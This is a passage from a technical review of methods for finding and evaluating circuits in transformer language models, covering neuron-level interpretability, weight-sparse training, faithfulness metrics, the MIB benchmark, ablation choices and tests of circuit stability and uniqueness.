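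In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful in practice. They report that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

### Replies from critics

Some researchers doubt that any of this makes models much easier to understand. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. This objection could hold even if neurons have clear meanings,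 because someone could know what every neuron represents without knowing how thousands of them work together.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) challenged the numbers by measuring how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of standard models.

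Goodfire's count also left out one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model assigns tokens to experts. inneratom-ai has not yet checked this in the model Goodfire used.

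These large numbers are consistent with the circuits of 200 neurons because prediction loss covers everything that affects the next token, while the agreement task isolates the choice between a singular and a plural verb. Most neurons that help predict the sentence do not affect that choice. Still, a complete explanation of a large model's prediction would involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, whether or not each has a clear meaning.

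In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The residual stream requires much more compression. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, each writing along its own direction into a stream of only 768 dimensions, so most of these directions must overlap. Linsefors argues that superposition in the neurons as well would produce too much interference.

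If Linsefors is right, neurons are good nodes for MLP layers, but researchers would still need another way to describe what the residual stream carries. This view fits the evidence better than either extreme. Neuron circuits can be small and their strong activations fairly easy to describe, but the 90% figure comes from an informal audit with flexible criteria. inneratom-ai plans to test that figure with a labelling study.

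### Training models to have small circuits

All these methods try to interpret a model after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead trained models to be easier to interpret. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights until, in the sparsest models, only about one in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then had only a few input and output connections.

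The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they trained masks to find the smallest circuit that reached a fixed level of performance. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. Deleting only a task's circuit severely impaired performance on that task.

In one task, a model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. The first MLP layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One indicates that a quotation mark is present, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal as a key and the second as a value, so the final token attends to the opening mark and copies its type. Unlike an attribution graph, this circuit also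 explains why the head attends where it does.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. At each token, a head averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but the same two among 100 tokens give 0.02, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long lists. It did, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so studying the sparse model also revealed a weakness in them.

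At a fixed model size, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger without adding nonzero weights improves both, but the researchers have struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe these sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and do not expect them to match the most capable systems. People also spent about a day interpreting each of the three circuits, which were for tasks chosen because they looked simple.

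Gao and colleagues are also trying to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, and small networks called bridges translate activations between the two at every layer. The sparse model serves as a readable substitute for the whole dense model, including its attention layers. The results are preliminary, and as with transcoders, a substitute that produces the same activations may compute them differently from the original.

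A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually. The same was not true of dense models such as Pythia-70M. Even if most neurons in a dense model have a clear meaning, the individual weights that connect them may not.

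## Measuring how well a circuit reproduces the behaviour

Whether its nodes are attention heads, features or neurons, a circuit should reproduce the behaviour when researchers ablate the rest of the model. The usual measure of this is faithfulness:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the metric, such as the average logit difference, $N$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit alone, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. If the full model scores 4 and the fully ablated model scores −1, a circuit that scores 3 has a faithfulness of $(3+1)/(4+1) = 0.8$. Some studies leave out the fully ablated score. Wang and colleagues got their 87% for the IOI circuit by dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, which would give 75% in this example.

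A circuit that scores 5 has a faithfulness of 1.2, because it favours the correct answer more strongly than the full model does. That is fine if the goal is only to find the parts that help the model answer correctly, but if the goal is to explain the model, 1.2 is as far off as 0.8. The circuit has probably left out parts that lower the score, such as the negative name movers in IOI.

### One score for many circuit sizes

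Most search methods rank the edges, and someone then has to decide how many to keep. To avoid judging a method by one such decision, Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. They summarise the results in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk,$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a proportion $k$ of the edges. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards performance, so higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, penalises any departure from the model, so zero is best. If faithfulness is 0.8 over half the range of sizes and 1.2 over the other half, CPR is 1, the same as for a perfect copy of the model, but CMD is 0.2.

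The two measures also use different circuits. For CPR, Mueller and colleagues keep the edges with the highest scores. For CMD, they keep those with the largest absolute scores, because an edge that lowers the metric is also part of the model's behaviour.

Both measures give large circuits most of the weight. The ten sizes include nothing between 50% and 100%, and the calculation joins neighbouring points with straight lines. A method whose circuits reproduce none of the behaviour until they contain the whole model therefore gets a CMD of $0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75$, which is about what random circuits get. Circuits with less than 1% of the edges barely affect either measure. If a method's circuits reproduce none of the behaviour at sizes up to 1% and all of it from 2% onwards, its CMD is about 0.014. In GPT-2 small, 1% is about 320 edges, far more than the 68 that ACDC needed for greater-than prompts.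 A low CMD is therefore poor evidence that a method can find small circuits.

### Results on MIB

The table gives CMD for some of the methods and tasks in MIB, Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. All the tests use counterfactual values for ablation. A dash means the method was too slow or needed too much memory.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | IOI, Llama-3.1 | ARC Easy, Llama-3.1 | ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 |
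|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blending prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| UGS | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | – |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
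| Node-level integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The version of EAP-IG that blends prompts did best on average. Its CMD on IOI was between 0.01 and 0.04 in all four models. It did much worse on ARC Challenge, where plain EAP did slightly better than it. Information flow routes, which never intervene on the model, sometimes did no better than random circuits.

Exact patching does not always perform best, which is surprising because EAP and EAP-IG only approximate the effects it measures. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer prompts, and it misses redundant edges because it tests each edge alone in an otherwise intact model. Missing redundant edges can't fully explain the rankings, though, because UGS samples combinations of edges and was not the best method either.

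Node-level circuits scored poorly partly because MIB counts a node as all its outgoing edges, including those the behaviour doesn't use. A single component could exceed the smallest permitted circuit size, so Mueller and colleagues selected individual coordinates of each component's output instead. In GPT-2 small, each of a component's 768 output coordinates counts as 1/768 of every outgoing edge. Arora and colleagues later criticised these coordinates as arbitrary units, so MIB's results are weak evidence against node-level circuits in general.

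On the multiple-choice colour questions, node-level circuits had the highest CPR in both Gemma-2 (1.71) and Llama-3.1 (1.87), but their CMDs were a mediocre 0.29 and 0.33. EAP-IG's circuits for IOI in Gemma-2 had a CPR of 3.20, which means that, averaged over circuit sizes, they favoured the correct name about three times as strongly as the full model did. They might help someone find parts that promote the right answer, but they are not good copies of the model.

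### The shared task and newer results

Three teams submitted eight circuit discovery methods to the 2025 shared task based on MIB. One team averaged the edge scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and an Edge Pruning run that started from EAP-IG's scores. This ensemble had the highest CPR on IOI, with 2.43 in GPT-2 small and 1.88 in Qwen-2.5.

Another team kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how it selected edges. Some edges have a positive score on one sample of prompts and a negative score on another, so the team resampled the training prompts many times and removed edges whose sign was unstable. It then reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and filled the rest by absolute score. The team also replaced greedy selection with integer programming, which searches for the best set of yes-or-no choices under given constraints. The resulting CMDs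 were mostly close to those of EAP-IG, but on colour questions in Llama-3.1 the CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG.

The third team scored whole paths from input to output. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, its circuit-model distance (CMD), where lower is better, was 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5. Arad and colleagues, who reported the results, found no clear winner.

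The gains are also less certain than they look. Arad and colleagues label all the scores as private test set results, but their baseline figures are identical to those Mueller and colleagues reported for the public set. On the private set, EAP-IG had a CPR of 1.89 on IOI in GPT-2 small, the same as the edge-selection team's score, though the ensemble's 2.43 is still a clear improvement.

CPR and CMD disagreed more sharply in 2026. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) introduced JuntaLearner, which learns to rank components from the effects of patching them in groups, and compared its circuits with those from *Matryoshka attribution* on twelve combinations of model and task from MIB. Matryoshka attribution had the higher CPR, but its average CMD was about 0.92, worse than that of MIB's random circuits, while JuntaLearner's was about 0.24. Matryoshka attribution's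 circuits had overshot the model by a wide margin.

However, they did better than random on a score that gives small circuits more weight, because their faithfulness rose earlier as the circuits grew. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this the circuit recognition score (CRS). It averages faithfulness over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, so going from 1% to 2% of the model counts about as much as going from 10% to 20%. It also caps faithfulness at 1, so overshooting is neither rewarded nor penalised.

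In an example from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, the choice of measure reverses the result. On subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, one ranking recovers the behaviour gradually from the smallest circuits onwards, while the other recovers nothing until the circuit includes about 1% of the model, and then overshoots.

| Measure | Early recovery | Late recovery | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPR (higher is better) | 0.94 | 1.01 | Late |
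| CMD (lower is better) | 0.06 | 0.05 | Late |
| CRS (higher is better) | 0.76 | 0.59 | Early |

Someone who plans to read the circuit would probably prefer the early one. Plotting faithfulness against circuit size shows both the overshoot and the late start, so the curve is worth publishing along with any summary score.

### Models with known circuits

A circuit can be faithful and still contain the wrong edges. Checking the edges requires a model whose circuit is already known, but *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that no established way exists to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer. Researchers therefore build models around circuits they have chosen.

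Tracr compiles a short program directly into a transformer's weights. The resulting model carries out the program exactly, but it is very unlike a trained model because most of its weights and activations are zero and none of its features are in superposition. A circuit discovery method could do well on such a model by exploiting the zeros.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic transformers to follow known circuits. Of the 86 models, 85 are based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. They assigned each step of the algorithm to particular components of a new transformer. During training, they copied a step's value from a run on one input into a run on another, in both the algorithm and the transformer, and penalised any difference between the algorithm's output and the transformer's.

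This alone does not prevent the remaining components from contributing to the output, because the training never patches them. Gupta and colleagues therefore patch those components too, and penalise any change in the output. They trained their 16 main models until both kinds of test succeeded on all the validation data. But when *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* applied the procedure to 30 more programs, only eight of the resulting models passed a check of whether they had kept the intended circuit.

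On the 16 main models, ACDC and EAP-IG both recovered the circuits well, and EAP did poorly. Mueller and colleagues trained a similar model for IOI, with six layers of four heads, and found that the methods ranked in a different order. They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the method ranks a random edge from the circuit above a random edge from outside it. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing should average 0.5.

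| Method | Edge recovery |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 |
| EAP, ablating with averages | 0.78 |
| UGS | 0.74 |
| EAP, ablating with counterfactual values | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending prompts | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 |

Exact patching usually ranked the wrong edges above the right ones. The version of EAP-IG with the best average CMD only tied with information flow routes, which had some of the worst CMDs. But these results come from a single small model, so the exact order of the methods deserves little weight.

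The bigger limitation is that the training removes some of what makes natural models difficult to analyse. It discourages any component outside the circuit from affecting the answer, whereas GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over when others fail. Each model also performs only one task, so it has too few features to show superposition, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. A natural model may also have several circuits that each produce the behaviour, in which case there is no single correct list of edges to recover.

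Gupta and colleagues found that InterpBench models behave more like ordinarily trained models than Tracr models do. When they ablated the components that ACDC had rejected at a range of thresholds, the accuracy of ordinarily trained models correlated better with that of InterpBench models than with that of Tracr models. InterpBench is useful for catching errors in a method, but success on it is only modest evidence that the method will work on a large language model.

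### How the ablation changes the score

Even in a compiled model, the correct circuit can depend on the ablation method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-examined the compiled proportion model in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. One of the model's edges carries only token positions. Setting this edge to zero destroys that information, so the edge belongs in the circuit, but replacing its value with its value on a counterfactual input leaves the positions unchanged, so the edge can be left out.

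Conmy and colleagues searched with counterfactual values but counted the edges needed under zero ablation as correct. When Miller and colleagues counted the edges needed under counterfactual ablation, all three search algorithms they tested recovered both Tracr circuits perfectly. This mismatch may not fully explain Conmy and colleagues' low scores, because their counterfactual inputs also had scrambled positions. But it shows that a method can find the right edges for one type of ablation and still score poorly if it is graded against the edges needed under another.

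The same problem affects circuits in trained models. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured the faithfulness of four IOI circuits in GPT-2 small under three ablations, one of which used Li and Janson's learned values.

| Circuit | Averages | Counterfactual values | Learned values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.17 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
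| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 1.49 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The Edge Pruning circuit is the furthest from the model with averages but the closest with counterfactual values. The second result is unsurprising because Edge Pruning trains with counterfactual values. Neither column alone is a fair ranking of the four methods.

Miller and colleagues list six choices behind a score for how well a circuit reproduces the behaviour, including which units to ablate, what to replace them with and at which token positions. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made all the same choices. They then varied the choices for Wang and colleagues' circuit. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score considerably, while ablating at every token position, rather than following the positions named in the circuit, lowered it. Some combinations gave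 scores above 100% and others below 0%. The combination that most closely matched Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, with specific edges at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%.

The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives $1.75/2.05 = 85\%$. Dividing first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. When Miller and colleagues divided first, the IOI circuit's score was substantially higher.

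Some of these choices have a right answer. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit of edges by ablating edges, and testing a circuit with specified positions at those positions. Other choices change which task the circuit is tested on. Under zero ablation, the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit has to work out both that a name should come next and which name. Replacing activations with their averages over similar prompts preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to work out which one. Seth and colleagues built their toolkit to report several checks instead of one score because changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods.

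### Failures that an average hides

Even with a fixed ablation, an average score near 1 can result from errors that cancel out. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.5 on half the prompts and 1.5 on the other half averages 1 without matching the model on any of them. For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

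uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, did this for three circuits that researchers had found by hand. For each task, they combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 counterfactual prompts, which gave a million pairs. They then measured the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's on every pair.

| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
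|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

This test is harsher than the original ones. The usual IOI pairs differ only in the names, but these pairs could also differ in the place and the object. KL divergence also covers tokens other than the two names, so a circuit can have a high mean divergence here even if it preserves most of the logit difference.

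The worst cases are more informative than the averages because some of them follow a pattern. For IOI, the worst cases often involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit may become active in romantic contexts. The dataset had only eight objects, so objects it didn't include could cause similar failures. For docstrings, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same counterfactual prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the original prompt did not contain it, so the ablated parts still strongly influenced the answer.

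The greater-than circuit did better, giving the same most likely answer as the model even in its ten worst cases. It did worst in these cases because the original prompt had a late year, such as 94, which leaves few valid answers, while the counterfactual year ended in 01, which allows almost any.

A random sample can bound how large most failures are. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that with 1,049 independent pairs, one can be 95% confident that the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. This doesn't bound failures on the remaining 1% of pairs, or on prompts of a different kind.

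Zhang and colleagues checked whether circuits repeat the model's mistakes. In one of their IOI test sets, GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on only 225 of 26,000 prompts. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model on more than 99% of those prompts but repeat none of its mistakes.

Wang and colleagues' circuit comes close to doing that. Under mean ablation, where its faithfulness was 0.96, it agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. The EAP-IG circuit, with 6,498 edges, reproduced 41.7% of the errors. Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce about half of them. EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge Pruning were all used to search for circuits that match the model's full output, so the failure to reproduce errors is not simply a result of selecting circuits for correct answers.

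The rarity of errors in IOI doesn't fully explain why circuits reproduce so few of them. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in an ACDC search, the share of errors that the circuits reproduced rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

Errors may also be harder to reproduce because the model was nearly undecided, which seems to explain some results on ARC Challenge. A circuit with 2% of Llama-3.1's edges matched 80.0% of the model's correct answers and 54.9% of its errors, but only 46.7% of the correct answers with margins as narrow as those of the errors. On IOI, the circuits still reproduced errors less often than correct answers with equally narrow margins.

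Zhang and colleagues then searched for heads to add to Wang and colleagues' circuit and added 63 nodes, each a head at a particular token position. On the test set with 225 errors, this raised the share of errors the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. Adding a similar number of random nodes helped less. The original circuit had therefore omitted heads that often decide the answer when the model gets it wrong, and its average score barely reflected this.

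## Testing whether a circuit is necessary, stable and unique

A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour perfectly but explain it poorly. The full model, taken as its own circuit, has a faithfulness of 1 but explains nothing. A smaller circuit can mislead if edges A and B are redundant, because the search may keep only A and a reader may wrongly conclude that B plays no part. Removing the circuit from the model would reveal the mistake, because B would preserve the behaviour. Repeating the search might also reveal it, by returning B instead of A.

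### Removing the circuit and its edges

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests for such problems in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They applied the tests to the two circuits compiled with Tracr and to four that researchers had found by hand in trained transformers.

Their equivalence test compares the circuit's score with the model's on each prompt. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score minus the model's, the test requires

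$$\left| P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right| < 0.1,$$

so the circuit must score higher than the model on between 40% and 60% of prompts. The independence test ablates the circuit and keeps the rest of the model. If the circuit did all the work, the score of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's score.

To test minimality, Shi and colleagues first estimated how much removing an irrelevant edge typically changes the score. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and recorded the change, repeating this 1,000 to 10,000 times. Removing an edge of the original circuit should change the score more than at least 90% of these removals did, and the edge counts as unnecessary if there is good evidence that it does not.

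| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: proportion | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Compiled: reversal | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The induction and docstring circuits come from toy transformers. The two circuits from GPT-2 small, IOI and greater-than, failed every test. The equivalence failures are the least worrying, because even a circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt would fail that test. The minimality failures matter more, because Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and about 50% of those in the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

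Passing these tests isn't conclusive either. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests unless there is enough evidence of a problem in the data, so passing is easier with a small dataset. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real problem. The docstring circuit passed the minimality test even though a few of its edges make no difference. That test compares a circuit's edges with random edges, which had almost no effect in that model, so the threshold for passing was very low.

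The researchers also tried easier tests, in which the IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a random circuit that keeps each edge with a probability of 90% would keep all of 100 essential edges only about three times in 100,000.

Ablating any of the four hand-found circuits did more damage than ablating a random set of equally many edges outside it. However, on IOI and greater-than, ablating the whole model with counterfactual values did less damage than ablating only the circuit. The size of the damage is therefore a poor measure of how much of the mechanism a circuit contains. With zero ablation, ablating the whole model no longer did less damage than ablating only the circuit.

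### Repeating the search

Most search methods average each edge's score over a set of prompts, so the scores depend on which prompts are used. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much the circuit changes when the prompts change. They tested EAP, EAP-IG and related methods on IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement, in GPT-2 small and two billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2.

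The scores vary a lot across prompts even without any approximation. When the researchers patched each edge exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of its effect was often about half the mean. The standard deviation of EAP's estimates often exceeded their mean.

To compare circuits, they used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges in both circuits by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 72 have an index of 72/128, or 0.56. They ran the search on 100 datasets made by bootstrap resampling, which draws prompts at random from the original dataset and allows repeats. They also ran it on freshly generated prompts and on paraphrases. Circuit error in the table is the fraction of prompts on which the circuit and the model give different answers.

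| What changed | Mean overlap between circuits | Standard deviation of overlap, relative to the mean | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts | 0.561 | 0.335 | 0.440 |
| Newly generated prompts | 0.790 | 0.132 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.131 | 0.150 |

The gap between the first two rows is odd, because resampling imitates collecting new prompts and should give a similar result. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in the prompts while individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise, but this doesn't explain why new prompts gave more overlap than resampling. The error in the last row looks better partly because it leaves out the agreement task, whose prompts the researchers did not paraphrase and whose circuits had high errors in at least one of the Llama models.

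Overlap was lower in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small. Settings also had a large effect on which edges a circuit contained. On greater-than prompts in the instruction-tuned Llama model, two versions of EAP-IG produced circuits with similar errors (19% and 20%), but one circuit had 28 edges, the other had 10, and they shared only three. The versions differed in how they combined scores across prompts and in which values replaced the ablated activations. Some IOI circuits overlapped just as little, but they disagreed with the model on about 70% of prompts, so their low overlap is poor evidence about faithful circuits.

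Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets is above 0.8. For an overlap of 0.8, two circuits of equal size would have to share about 89% of their edges. They tested only EAP and its relatives, but any method that averages over prompts and then applies a cut-off faces a similar problem.

Unstable results may come from noise in a small dataset rather than from a model having several valid circuits. More prompts of the same kind would reduce the noise, but they would not distinguish between two different circuits that explain the behaviour equally well.

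### Counting every explanation of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, an earlier study by the same group, showed that this second problem can be severe. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough that they could test every possible circuit, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly on their own.

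The researchers then looked for ways to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fit its activations. They found an average of 536 consistent labellings per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total. XOR, for example, can be computed as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These two procedures always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

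The researchers then started instead with two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for neurons that could represent their variables. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. So even a test that intervenes on the variables could not identify a single algorithm, or a single place for it in the network.

As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though not significantly beyond four gates. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

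These counts probably exaggerate the problem for language models. Some of the circuits may differ from others only by including unneeded neurons, and XOR has only four combinations of inputs, which rule out far fewer explanations than thousands of varied prompts would. But preferring the sparsest circuits still left more than one explanation, so extra neurons cannot account for all the ambiguity.

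### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Makou and colleagues looked for the same ambiguity in trained language models, using the copying task in which they varied only how common the words were. Each prompt has five random words, a sixth word to remember, ten distractors, and then the first five words again, after which the model should produce the sixth word. The counterfactual prompt replaces the repeated words, so nothing indicates which word to copy.

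The researchers grouped the words into four bands by their frequency in the models' training text, and a fifth condition mixed the bands at natural frequencies. Each band had 703 lower-case words with the same distribution of lengths. The researchers ran ACDC on three fresh samples of words for every condition in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The experiments took about 736 hours of processor time.

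In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, which at first suggested that the circuits were specialised. To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the edges found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. If edges found only with rare words were specialised for rare words, adding them should mainly improve accuracy on rare words.

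| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy gained, own condition | Accuracy gained, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 points | 28.2 points |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 points | 43.4 points |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 points | 48.5 points |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 points | 73.3 points |

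Between 81% and 97% of the gain carried over to the other conditions, while the same number of random edges added only one to three points. Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialisation, meaning that the circuits look different but the differences do not reflect different computations.

Much of the variation also appeared when the researchers repeated the search within one band. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the edges recurred in all three runs, yet each circuit worked about equally well on the prompts from the other runs. Ablating any of the 75 circuits reduced the model's accuracy to below 0.5%. A circuit can therefore be necessary as a whole even though many of its edges have substitutes.

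The edges common to all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. Edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% in every model larger than Pythia-70M. Redundancy can explain the difference. If two edges are interchangeable and some conditions keep one while the rest keep the other, neither edge is common to all five, but the one kept more often is found in at least three.

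Two further tests supported the same conclusion. The first used EAP-IG, which selected substantially different edges from ACDC, but its circuits also had no consistent advantage on their own band. In the second, the researchers swapped the residual stream at the final position between prompts from different bands, without using the circuits. In the four larger models, the answer followed the swapped activations at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

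Some signs of specialisation remained. The advantage on a circuit's own condition was only about two to three points, but statistically significant in every model. It vanished under zero ablation, which also reduced the larger models to near-chance accuracy, leaving little to measure. With averages in place of zeros, the advantage was five to seven points in the three largest models, but varied too much to be significant. These checks are good evidence against large differences between bands, but they do not rule out small ones.

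Whole circuits sometimes transferred better in one direction than the other. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands were 71.7% accurate on rarer words. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words, which included most of the edges in the others.

### Could the tests have found a real difference?

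A test that never finds specialisation would have given the same result, so Makou and colleagues built a task with two known mechanisms. The first token in each prompt determines whether a small transformer should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training.

Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the MLPs in the same layers did the reverse. The researchers ran the full search on these six.

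This time, the circuits differed between rules. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly between runs. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, and the components specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The pipeline can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when attention heads carry out one and MLPs the other. Two mechanisms that compete inside a pretrained model may be much harder to separate.

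The researchers also extracted 75 circuits for subject–verb agreement. Between 94% and 99% of the benefit from condition-specific edges transferred, and edges shared by most conditions again recovered nearly all the accuracy. Pythia-410M was the only model whose circuits had a significant advantage on their own band (1.9 points). Circuits for rarer words were no longer consistently larger.

The study covers one family of models, two simple tasks and one kind of variation in the prompts. The circuits also leave out token positions and the signals inside components, so these tests could miss differences like those Franco and colleagues found in the signals to one name mover head.

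### Scoring only the selected edges

The way researchers score a circuit can hide missing edges. Edge-level scoring keeps only the edges the search selected, while source-level scoring keeps every outgoing edge from any component with at least one selected edge. If a search selects two of a head's 200 outgoing edges, source-level scoring keeps all 200.

Makou and colleagues measured the difference between source-level and edge-level scoring on the edges common to all five conditions. Source-level scoring raised accuracy by 85 percentage points in Pythia-1.4B, enough to make a badly incomplete circuit look almost faithful, and by 22 points in Pythia-70M. The complete Pythia-1.4B circuits were already about 88% accurate with edge-level scoring, so source-level scoring could raise their accuracy far less.

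Source-level scoring is still reasonable if the claim is only about which components matter.

### Proving that a circuit matches the model

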